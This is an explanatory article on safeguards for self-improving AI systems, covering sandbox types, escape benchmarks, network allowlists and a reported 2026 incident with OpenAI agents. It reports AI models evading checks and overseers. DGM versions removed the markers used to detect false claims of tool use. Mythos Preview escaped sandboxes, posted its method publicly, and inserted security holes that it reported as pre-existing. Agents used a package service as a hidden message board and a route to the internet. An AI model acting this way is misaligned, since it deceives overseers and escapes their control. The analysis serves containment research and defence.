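# Sandboxes, time limits, network restrictions and human review for self-improving AI systems

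## What self-improving AI systems change about themselves, and how they are contained

A self-improving AI system changes its own code, prompts, tools, memory or weights and uses the changed version to make further changes. Such systems usually have two layers, a foundation model and a scaffold. The foundation model is a large pretrained model, such as Anthropic's Claude, that supplies the reasoning. Its weights are the numbers set in training. The scaffold is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent, a program that can carry out tasks on a computer. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) and its successor Hyperagents (2026) rewrite their scaffolds but not their models' weights.

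Self-improving AI systems write their own next versions, so developers surround them with safeguards. The most common is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Developers also set time limits, restrict network access and have people review the changes. How much protection each safeguard must provide depends on what the system may change and on who or what decides whether a change is good.

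### From proof to tests

The strictest way to contain a self-improving system, and one of the oldest, comes from *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), which describes a hypothetical machine that rewrites its own software only after finding a proof that the rewrite is useful. Its first program contains a problem solver, which need not be a good one, and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms, which are formal statements describing the hardware, the costs and rewards of actions, whatever the designers know about the environment, the first program itself, and a utility function that expresses the total success the machine can expect over its remaining life. The searcher systematically generates pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof about it. Once a proof establishes that its rewrite is useful, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the whole program, including the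 proof searcher.

In simplified notation, the theorem that the machine needs is

$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the present program and go on searching})$$

where $u$ is expected utility from that moment on. The right-hand side includes the value of every better rewrite that the searcher might still find. A rewrite that merely improves on the present code therefore fails if waiting promises more. This is how Schmidhuber arrives at his global optimality theorem: provided the axioms are consistent, starting an accepted rewrite has higher utility than waiting for any alternative. The proof also reaches forward, because the utility of switching includes the effects of all the later changes that the new program will make.

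Because the machine makes only changes that it can prove are improvements, it misses many others. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would miss some improvements. A realistic machine would also miss those whose proofs do not fit into its time and memory. The guarantee that a change is an improvement also depends on the axioms, and it applies to any utility function that someone can write down formally, including a badly chosen one.

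Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement for proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They argue that in practice nobody can prove that a change to a modern AI system will help. For example, a new testing tool that seems useful to a coding agent may confuse it in a set-up the tool was not tuned for. Their system, the DGM, makes the change first and then measures the result on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with automatic scoring. The evaluator, meaning the tests or scoring program used to score each version, replaces the proof searcher. Its results are much weaker evidence than a proof in Schmidhuber's sense, which covers the machine's whole future. A benchmark score is noisy and covers only the properties measured by some dozens of tasks.

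### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The DGM begins with a single coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeatedly chooses an existing version of the agent, modifies it and scores the result.

The choice comes from the archive, the stored collection of earlier versions and their scores, from which new versions branch. Versions with high scores have a better chance of becoming a parent, and versions that already have many children have a worse one. For the successor system, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, print the formula of a closely similar rule (Jenny Zhang is first author of both papers). Each version $i$ gets a weight

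$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{mid})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, $\alpha_{mid}$ the average score of the three best versions and $n_i$ the number of its children that compiled. A version's chance of selection is its share of the total weight. Suppose the three best versions average 0.45. A version that scores 0.50 and has four children gets a weight of about 0.12, while a version that scores 0.30 and has none gets about 0.18. The weaker one is the likelier parent. No version's chance ever falls to zero, so an early and mediocre version can return as the ancestor of a later one.

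In the modification step that follows, the foundation model receives the parent's code, the log of its attempt at one benchmark task, the solution it produced, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. The parent cannot see those tests while it works on the task. The prompt instructs the model to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability and to avoid fixes that would help only with that task. The parent then implements the proposal in its own code, as it would an ordinary programming job, to produce a child.

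Each child is scored in stages to save money. It first attempts 10 tasks, and if it shows it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. In the experiment on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from public code repositories, a child attempted another 140 tasks if it solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranked among the two best in the archive. Each attempt is a run, which is one execution of an agent inside a sandbox, so a single iteration may contain many runs. If every child in an 80-iteration experiment had passed the first stage, the first two stages alone would have taken 4,800 runs.

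The last step is a gate, a check that a modification must pass before it takes effect. The system archives children that compile and can still edit a codebase, and discards the rest. A child does not have to score higher than its parent. In the SWE-bench experiment, the best agent's lineage (the chain of modifications from the first version to a later one) included two children, at iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents.

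Zhang and colleagues ran this cycle for 80 iterations, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, the first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best later one 50.0%. On Polyglot, a smaller benchmark in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from the sort of changes a software engineer would make. The agent became able to view a file by line ranges and to replace a given string instead of overwriting the whole file, as the first agent had to. Other changes had it make several attempts at a task, use another model to pick the best, and keep a history of what earlier attempts had tried. Two control experiments did worse. Progress tapered off early when the first agent wrote all the modifications, and one bad change made the following ones harder when the system kept only its latest working version.

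These figures are out of date. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a 2024 model, to modify themselves and attempt the SWE-bench tasks, and o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, to attempt the Polyglot tasks. Even in 2025 the best agent scored below the leading closed systems on SWE-bench. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had filtered for solvable tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of that subset and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of 138 problems that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

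The rise from 20.0% to 50.0% is still evidence of improvement, because the first and last agents used the same model on the same benchmark. A test on a different benchmark provides better evidence. Zhang and colleagues took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench and tested it on Polyglot, which had not been used in its evolution. It solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the first agent.

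### What Hyperagents adds

The DGM could not change one part of its improvement process, the step that reads the logs and decides what to improve. Its designers had written that step by hand, for coding. They also assumed that a better coder is a better self-improver. This makes sense when the system's tasks and its self-modification are both programming, but it fails for tasks such as writing poetry, where improvement does not make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

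Hyperagents removes the fixed step. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which proposes and writes changes to the program. The meta agent may edit any line, including its own instructions. It starts with only a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the codebase, the location of earlier results, and the number of iterations left. Hyperagents keeps the DGM's archive and its cycle of selection, modification and scoring.

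On the full Polyglot coding benchmark, Hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, doing about as well as the original DGM. The two systems differed more on tasks outside coding. One task was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. Another was to write reward functions, the formulas that define success for a simulated four-legged robot in training. After 100 iterations, Hyperagents, which changes its meta agent automatically, had a median accuracy of 0.710 on paper decisions, and its robotics score had risen from 0.060 to 0.372. The original DGM, which has a coding-specific step, had a median of 0.0 on both tasks. A version of the DGM that people had adapted to these tasks by hand reached 0.590 and 0.348, and its difference from Hyperagents was not statistically significant.

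The meta agents also built tools for themselves. Several wrote code that tracked scores across versions and stored notes on what had worked. According to one note, version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, version 64 was better balanced, and the next change should combine the two. In another case, the system's own bias check showed that the task agent was accepting 99% of papers, with 49% accuracy. After a correction, accuracy rose to 63%.

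To find out whether such equipment is useful in general, Zhang and colleagues defined a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent $M$, which the experimenters keep fixed, gets $k$ attempts to produce better versions of a task agent $A$:

$$\text{imp@}k = \max_{A'} \text{score}(A') - \text{score}(A)$$

where $A'$ ranges over the versions it produces. In the experiments the validation score picks the best version and a separate set of test tasks gives the final figure. The researchers took hyperagents from the paper-review and robotics experiments, choosing those whose descendants had improved most, and set them to a new job: grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. With 50 attempts the median imp@50 was 0.630. For the initial meta agent it was 0.0. When the researchers transferred only the meta agent and put back the original task agent, they still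 got 0.620, against 0.100 for transferring only the task agent. What carried over was the skill at making improvements.

Part of the gap between 0.630 and 0.0 comes from learning the required answer format, which the initial task agent did not follow and so scored zero. Each condition had five repetitions. The gap was smaller in a longer experiment. When the system could keep changing its meta agent for 200 iterations, it reached 0.610 from the initial agent and 0.640 from the transferred ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred meta agents seem to have sped up improvement more than they raised the final score.

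Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they froze the foundation models, kept the tasks and evaluation protocol fixed, and saw improvement level off within a few hundred iterations. They suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may explain the plateau, and they say their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### What stays out of reach

Both systems have a boundary between what they may edit and what they may not.

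| Component | Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Hyperagents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold for solving tasks: prompts, tools, workflow | Editable | Editable |
| Meta agent | Partly editable: the agent that writes the change can change, the step that decides what to improve cannot | Editable |
| Parent selection | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments, editable in one side experiment |
| Evaluator and task data | Fixed | Fixed |
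| Weights of the foundation model | Fixed | Fixed |
| Number of iterations | Fixed | Fixed |

The side experiment started with random parent selection and let the system rewrite the rule. In every repetition, the meta agent produced a version of a textbook method that gives a bonus to candidates the search has rarely tried. Average test performance was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the hand-written rule, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The system can evidently take over parent selection without the search failing, but it has not yet outperformed the hand-written rule.

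The boundary between what the system can change and what stays fixed is a design choice. Zhang and colleagues keep the evaluator and the outer loop fixed for safety, to prevent gaming, and to make experiments comparable. As future work, they describe letting the system change the exploration loop and the evaluation protocol, then the execution environment, and eventually the hardware. The execution environment contains the sandbox, so a system that could change it could edit its own containment. Most of the safeguards that the two papers report depend on the system being unable to do this.

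### The safeguards in both papers

The two papers describe much the same set of precautions:

- Agents run in sandboxes, which in Hyperagents are Docker containers (a common kind of isolated software environment) with a restricted workspace. This is to keep faulty or harmful code away from the host computer.
- Each execution has a time limit, and Hyperagents adds limits on memory and computing power. These are to stop a program that would otherwise run without end or use up the machine.
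- Network access is narrow, to prevent side effects on outside systems. Hyperagents has no general connection to the internet, though its agents can install common software packages from a mirror. An arrangement of this kind amounts to an allowlist, a list of the outside services that a sandboxed program is permitted to contact.
- The system may edit only its own code, and its tasks are predefined benchmarks. This limits what a modification can touch and is meant to make it harder to raise a score by tampering with the scoring.
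- The archive and logs preserve each change and its results, so that people can trace a problem and carry out a rollback, a return to an earlier version of the system.
- People supervise the experiments and look at code changes and performance, in order to catch behaviour that the automatic checks miss.

Hyperagents also withholds its final test tasks from the agents. This prevents the answers from leaking, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a system could still game the training tasks that guide its evolution.

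Human supervision is the least specific safeguard on the list. In the published pseudocode for both systems, a child enters the archive once it passes an automatic validity check, without needing a person's approval. Supervisors can still stop an experiment or undo a modification.

Zhang and colleagues reported no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents that the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) produced. The system did show objective hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a side experiment on false claims of tool use in which some versions removed the markers used to detect those claims. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, developed the DGM with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia.

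### The concern, and its two variables

Zhang and colleagues write in the safety discussion of their 2026 paper that systems which modify themselves in increasingly open-ended ways "can potentially evolve far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". Auditing a system means examining what changed in it, what it did and why, before or after a change takes effect. Zhang and colleagues add that safeguards such as sandboxing and controlled evaluation may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable.

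Both statements are forecasts, and neither is backed by a measurement of how fast people can audit such changes or how capable a system a given sandbox can contain. The researchers say their own experiments were within safe bounds. The DGM's pace supports this, since eighty iterations in two weeks is about one new version every four hours, which a single reviewer could plausibly have followed.

The concern involves two separate quantities, capability per run and the number of iterations. Capability per run is how difficult a task the agent can do in a single execution, including finding a weakness in its environment. The number of iterations is how many modifications separate the present version from one that people have examined. The warning in *Hyperagents* about strained safeguards refers to capability. Zhang and colleagues had stressed iterations in the earlier paper. They wrote that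 if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, the loop could amplify the resulting misalignment over successive generations, and that repeated self-modification could produce internal logic too complex for people to interpret.

The agent's ability and the number of iterations affect the safeguards differently. Sandboxes, network restrictions and time limits apply to each run separately and stay the same from the first run to the thousandth. Whether they hold depends mainly on whether the agent has become able to get past them, although a long experiment also gives it more attempts. Human review has to cover a growing number of changes, so even a system of constant ability can exhaust its reviewers if it keeps producing new versions. Both factors affect the evaluator, since a more capable agent is better at finding flaws in the scoring, and each further iteration gives selection another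 chance to favour a version that exploits one.

A system's capability and the number of changes it makes to itself can grow independently. The best DGM agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks with the model it had evolved on. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same scaffold solved 59.5%, while the first agent stayed at about 19%. The improvement took no further iterations, and a reviewer comparing the scaffold's code before and after would have found no change. In Hyperagents, scores plateau but the system keeps writing new versions, and somebody would still have to check each one.

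Counting iterations doesn't reliably measure how much work a system does, because the amount of work in each iteration can vary. Zhang and colleagues point out that evolved agents can call the foundation model more or fewer times per iteration, up to the timeout. An agent that plans its use of computing power could run an evolutionary search inside a single modification step, trying many variants and submitting only the best one, which the archive would show as one new version with one parent and one score.

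## How sandboxes isolate the code that agents run

A program in a sandbox still needs memory, files and processor time. It requests them through system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in whether these calls go directly to the host computer's kernel. If they do, a single flaw in that kernel can give the agent's code control of the host.

The foundation model usually runs outside the sandbox, on its developer's servers. The sandbox holds the scaffold and the programs the scaffold starts, so an escape exposes the host and anything the host can reach, but normally not the model's weights.

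### From process limits to disconnected machines

The lightest kind of sandbox is a set of process limits. The program runs directly on the host, and the operating system blocks its access to any file or network address outside a configured list. To escape, an agent would need a flaw in the host's kernel or a mistake in the list. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for users of its coding tools, rates the slowdown from these limits as very low. The limits can also make an agent more convenient to use. When Anthropic added them to Claude Code, its programming agent, permission prompts fell by 84%, according to the company's *How we contain Claude across products*.

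A container, the kind of sandbox that Hyperagents uses, gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but the host's kernel still handles the program's system calls. An agent can escape through a flaw in the kernel or the container software, or through a setting that grants the container more privileges than it needs. Containers slow programs down very little, but their strength depends on careful configuration. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a fairly strict configuration for a self-improving research agent. Each agent run starts in a fresh sandbox, and the local containers normally have no network connection and a system disk that the agent can read but not change.

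A user-space kernel sits between the agent and the host's kernel. One example, gVisor, intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself. An agent trying to escape would first have to exploit a flaw in gVisor, and would then have only limited access to the host's kernel. According to Anthropic, gVisor adds almost no delay to pure computation, but simple system calls take twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Coding agents install packages and run large test suites, so they may well experience much of this slowdown.

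A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. Software called a hypervisor separates it from the host, with help from the processor. An agent that took over the inner kernel would still need a flaw in the hypervisor, or in the devices it simulates, to get out. Anthropic rates the overhead as high, but lightweight versions have reduced it. One of these, Firecracker, can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. At that speed, starting a fresh machine for each of the 4,800 runs in an 80-iteration experiment would add about ten minutes.

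The practical problems of using a virtual machine can matter more than the lost time. Anthropic first ran the whole of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. It then moved the agent's control program outside and left only code execution inside. Customers' security software also could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The people supervising a self-improving system would face the same problem unless they built monitoring into the sandbox from the start.

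The strictest option is a machine with no physical connection to any network. Code could leave only if a person carried it out on a storage device, perhaps because the agent persuaded them to, or if the agent found a way to signal through the hardware itself. Disconnecting is difficult for systems like the DGM, which send requests to models on outside servers. A disconnected version would need its own copy of a foundation model and the hardware to run it, and someone would have to bring in every software package by hand.

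This order is only a rough guide. Anthropic warns that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, since their security depends heavily on the hypervisor and the simulated devices. In Anthropic's own products, established components such as hypervisors, gVisor and the kernel's system-call filter have been dependable, but a network proxy it wrote itself failed.

### Measured escapes

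The most direct test of containers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, and the University of Oxford. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 tasks. In each task, an agent works in a container with a known weakness planted in its settings, its software or the kernel, and has to read a file on the host. The agent is told to escape but not what the weakness is. In this "sandbox-within-a-sandbox", as AISI calls it, the host is itself a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container reaches nothing of value.

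Each model attempted each task five times, using at most 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both did well on tasks that a security professional would solve in under half an hour. These tasks include many careless settings found in real systems. Both models succeeded 40% of the time at the middle of five difficulty levels and never at the top two. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

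Newer models surpassed these results about two months later. Marchand and colleagues tested several, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every task. It failed 14 of roughly 90 attempts, and in all 14 the model's own actions had crashed the sandbox. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed between 30 and 32 times. The newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the earlier limit. In the first round, success had risen roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so some of the improvement comes from the larger budget.

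Scores on this benchmark depend on both a model's ability to escape and its willingness to try. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of attempts, well below the rate for the older GPT-5. It stopped working before its budget ran out in 92% of its failures, and about 46% of its attempts contain language that looks like a refusal. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but they could not check this. A developer who treats the 27% as a measure of ability could underestimate what the model would do under different instructions.

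The benchmark also cannot show how often agents escape from a well-maintained container, because every container in it has a planted weakness. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, reports a more reassuring result. In an outside group's evaluation, the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. Configuration and patching are therefore very important, and both are easy to get wrong. Marchand and colleagues discovered four unintended escape routes while building a test of sandbox escapes, two of which relied on default login details in the virtual machine.

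They recommend that developers treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient, and cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to use a hypervisor at minimum, with containers inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* gives some support to this advice, though Edera sells the product it tested. The company ran the same 18 scenarios against its own stronger isolation and says it blocked 16 outright. It describes the other two as a mitigated kernel attack and a storage setting the operator got wrong, and claims zero escapes for a properly configured deployment. The test shows that known routes out of a container no longer worked, but an agent looking for weaknesses in Edera's own software would be a harder test.

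AISI has also measured what an agent could do once it had a foothold in a network. Its test range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network without active defenders. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts in its first test. In later results, it finished in 3 of 10.

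A newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that notable jumps in capability do not always need a new model release. For a self-improving system, this means a sandbox test can go out of date when the provider updates the model.

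### When Mythos Preview was told to escape

Anthropic's system card also describes a test in which a simulated user told an earlier version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured sandbox and message the researcher in charge. The sandbox was supposed to allow access to only a few predetermined services. The model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher, who learned of the escape from that email.

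The user had asked the model to escape, so the escape is evidence of its ability. The model then posted details of its method, unprompted, on several public websites that were hard to find but open to anyone, which is evidence about its behaviour. Anthropic interprets the posting as an effort to demonstrate success and calls it concerning.

The sandbox that the model escaped was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, and the model showed no ability to reach those weights or Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic therefore says that the incident does not show the model fully escaping containment. This would do little to reassure the operator of a self-improving scaffold, because a copy of the scaffold's code, archive and tools on an outside server could keep working for as long as it had access to a foundation model.

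Models have also escaped sandboxes without being asked to. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models do this to complete a task. During training, Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. It used the access to download data that offered a shortcut on the assigned task.

### How small risks add up over many runs

A sandbox that nearly always holds can still fail during a long experiment. If every run has the same probability $p$ of an escape and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in $n$ runs is

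$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. This value is an assumption, chosen to show the effect of repetition.

| Number of runs | What it could correspond to | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 versions, one run each | 0.8% |
| 4,800 | 80 versions, 60 tasks each | 38% |
| 30,000 | 500 versions, 60 tasks each | 95% |

The assumed value happens to equal the rate at which Mythos Preview got around its network restrictions, which was 0.01% of training episodes. The observed rate shows that a value of this size is realistic, but it cannot be used to estimate $p$ for another system because it comes from one model in one company's training environments and covers only network restrictions.

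The chance of any escape over 4,800 runs stays below 1% only if $p$, the chance of an escape in a single run, is under about one in 480,000. A tester would need about 1.4 million independent runs without an escape to be 95% confident that $p$ was that low. A benchmark with five attempts per task can't provide that assurance, so developers have to rely on the design of the sandbox.

Runs of a self-improving system are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance of at least one escape. They usually share one sandbox design, so a flaw in it affects every run. If nine designs in ten have no flaw that the agent can find, and the tenth has one that it finds once in 1,000 runs, the average $p$ is still 0.0001, but the chance of at least one escape in 4,800 runs drops from 38% to about 10%. The escapes would also be clustered, with about five in an experiment that used the flawed design.

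Inheritance raises the risk of escape. A new version starts with its parent's code and tools, and in Hyperagents it can also read notes that earlier versions stored. A tool for exploring the file system or a record of a failed attempt could make the next attempt more likely to succeed. Suppose that $p$, the chance that a single run escapes, starts at 0.0001 and grows by 2% with each iteration. Over 80 iterations of 60 runs each, the chance of at least one escape is then 69%, compared with 38% if $p$ stays constant. The risk could jump after the first success, since later versions may inherit a working method. If the escape also improved the measured score, selection would favour the versions that used it.

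Experiments on both kinds of dependence give mixed results. Marchand and colleagues told models what the planted weakness was, as a note from an earlier version might. This roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks, while GPT-5 improved only when its token budget was small. Shared findings can evidently help a lot, but how much depends on the model.

Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, offer a rough comparison for repeated attempts. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and 5–6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and could adapt as they went. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, they would have succeeded within 100 attempts about 9.5% of the time. The measured rate may be lower because some targets resist every attempt, as in the example of the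 ten sandbox designs, but the single-attempt rate is rounded too coarsely to confirm this.

### Grading sandboxes layer by layer

People use the word sandbox for anything from a folder that a program cannot write to, up to a separate virtual machine. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project that began in March 2026, tries to make such set-ups comparable. It divides protection into seven layers and gives each layer two scores. Strength runs from 0 to 4:

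- 0 means no protection.
- 1 means a rule that the program can simply ignore.
- 2 means enforcement by other software.
- 3 means enforcement by the kernel that the program cannot undo.
- 4 means that the thing to be protected does not exist inside the sandbox at all.

Granularity, scored from 0 to 3, describes how finely an operator can set the rules. A score of 2.3 means strength 2 and granularity 3. A third dimension, portability, covers which systems the product runs on.

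None of the 26 products in the project covers all seven layers well, so the taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the higher score at each layer. One of its examples combines E2B, which runs agents in Firecracker virtual machines, with Warden, a tool that controls what agents may do.

| Layer | E2B | Warden | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from the host | 4.1 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Limits on memory, processor and disk | 4.2 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
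| Access to files | 4.1 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Access to the network | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Protection of passwords and keys | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Control of destructive actions | none | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Logging and audit | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The scores show that a strong virtual machine can still leave passwords readable. The taxonomy describes a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed passwords as the most common set-up, and says it gives a false sense of security. Taking the higher score of two products is optimistic because it assumes that the second adds no weaknesses of its own. An added protective layer can be the one that fails, as Anthropic's home-made proxy did.

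The project marks its first version as pending community review. Nearly all of its scores come from product documentation rather than hands-on tests, according to *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder. He tried to apply the scheme to the sandbox that OpenAI's models escaped before the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. From public disclosures, he could estimate a 2 for the network and a 0 or 1 for passwords and keys. He could not grade separation from the host, resource limits or file access because OpenAI had not published enough about them.

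His article points out that the scheme has no layer for responding after a sandbox fails, such as shutting the system down automatically or replacing stolen passwords, and that its logging score doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. The seven layers also don't cover the content of the changes that a self-improving system keeps from one run to the next.

### What a perfect sandbox would leave open

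A sandbox limits what code can do only while it runs inside. A self-improving system keeps some of that code and reuses it, perhaps somewhere with fewer restrictions. Zhang and colleagues did this on a small scale when they took the best DGM agent from one benchmark and used it on another. A company would do it on a larger scale if it evolved a coding agent in a sandbox and then gave it to its programmers. Even if the agent caused no damage in any of its runs, it could contain a flaw that matters only on a machine with real passwords and customer data.

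The Infinity Machine's runs take place in fresh sandboxes, but the system keeps prompts, tools, reusable skills and a playbook of lessons for later agents. Before a change takes effect, a component that agents cannot edit checks which files the change affects, whether performance has fallen, and whether costs have risen too far. Ganesan reports that the system's one attempt to adopt a playbook it had written for itself failed the cost check. These checks can stop a wasteful or damaging edit, but a tool that performs well on every test could pass them all and still contain a security hole.

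Anthropic has already seen a model write flawed code of this sort inside a working sandbox. When people asked earlier versions of Mythos Preview to look for security holes in software, the model occasionally inserted holes and reported them as if they had already been there. This happened in fewer than 0.0002% of completions, and Anthropic never saw the model try it on software in actual use. The sandbox worked each time, since nothing outside it changed, but anyone who trusted the result and copied the altered software out would have copied the new holes too.

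Developers also can't count on agents to recognise bad code. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a benchmark called RedCode that covers more than 4,000 test cases and 19 language models. The agents rejected risky operations on the computer more often than code with subtle bugs. A sandbox is well suited to containing the risky operations, but the buggy code can run inside it undetected.

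Stored text carries a similar risk. Anthropic warns that if a malicious instruction gets into an agent's memory or workspace, the agent loads it again every time it starts. Deleting the sandbox after each run does not remove the instruction if the memory is stored outside the sandbox. In a self-improving system, a parent agent could pass the instruction to its children along with useful notes, and every descendant would start with it.

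## How network restrictions work and where they failed

Network restrictions limit which outside machines the code in a sandbox can contact. A sandbox that protects its host can still leave other people's computers exposed, because most agents need some network connection. Coding agents use it to download software packages, and research agents use it to read web pages. Network restrictions failed several times in 2026, most seriously in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment with no direct internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

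### Four kinds of restriction

The strictest restriction is to give the sandbox no network connection. An agent can work this way even if its foundation model runs on an outside server, as long as the agent's control program stays outside the sandbox. The control program sends requests to the model, passes the model's commands into the sandbox and collects the output, so the code inside never opens a connection. But everything a task needs must be in the sandbox from the start.

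A firewall or a proxy (a program that relays traffic) enforces an allowlist, a list of permitted services, by blocking connections to anything else. It should run outside the sandbox, because a program that gained administrator rights inside could rewrite the list. An allowlist controls where a connection goes but not what the agent does with it. GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, accepts uploads as well as downloads. An operator can permit only downloads, but a request for a page can still carry a message. OpenAI found that agents in training had written messages to one another into web addresses, which a shared index page then stored.

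A package proxy allows narrower access, because the sandbox downloads software from an internal service instead of public package registries. Some operators fill this service in advance and disconnect it from the internet. Others let it fetch packages on demand, which is more convenient because nobody has to predict what the agents will need, but the proxy must then have its own internet connection.

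The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.org into the numerical address that computers use. A DNS filter translates only the names on an approved list. It is easy to set up, but a program that already has a numerical address can connect without a lookup, so the filter also needs a firewall that blocks unapproved addresses. Lookups themselves can also carry small amounts of data.

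### Why a permitted service extends an agent's reach

The number of entries on an allowlist says little about how much an agent could reach, because each permitted service has connections of its own. Let $D(x)$ be the set of machines that $x$ can contact directly. In the worst case, an agent $a$ can make every service it contacts pass on its requests, and its total reach $R(a)$ is

$$R(a) = D(a) \cup \bigcup_{s \in D(a)} R(s)$$

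An agent can reach every service it can contact directly, plus everything those services can reach. Suppose the allowlist has a single entry, a package proxy. If the proxy can contact any address on the internet, so can an agent that gains control of it. If a separate firewall lets the proxy contact only two package registries, the agent can contact those two registries and may be able to make them act on its behalf.

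An AI system on a restricted network can usually reach much less than its permitted services can, because those services normally relay only the requests they were built for. A flaw in a service, an overly permissive setting or a leaked password can remove that limit. To assess the exposure, an operator has to check what each permitted service can contact, and what those contacts can reach in turn.

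A shared service also connects the sandboxes. If two isolated agents can write to the same package store, one can leave a file there and the other can read it. OpenAI's agents did this with the login details OpenAI had given them for installing software, without exploiting any flaw.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of its models. It was mainly testing an unreleased research model that it had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, along with GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. The benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to find a security weakness in software and write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of the weakness. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag.

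To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The agents' containers had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory fetched the packages from the internet.

The problem had started two months earlier, during training, when an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in Artifactory on 12 May asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents were also using Artifactory to reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the later security incident did not know how significant it was.

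On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to the evaluation and its message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login details from new workloads and blocked the flaw it had found. OpenAI restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July.

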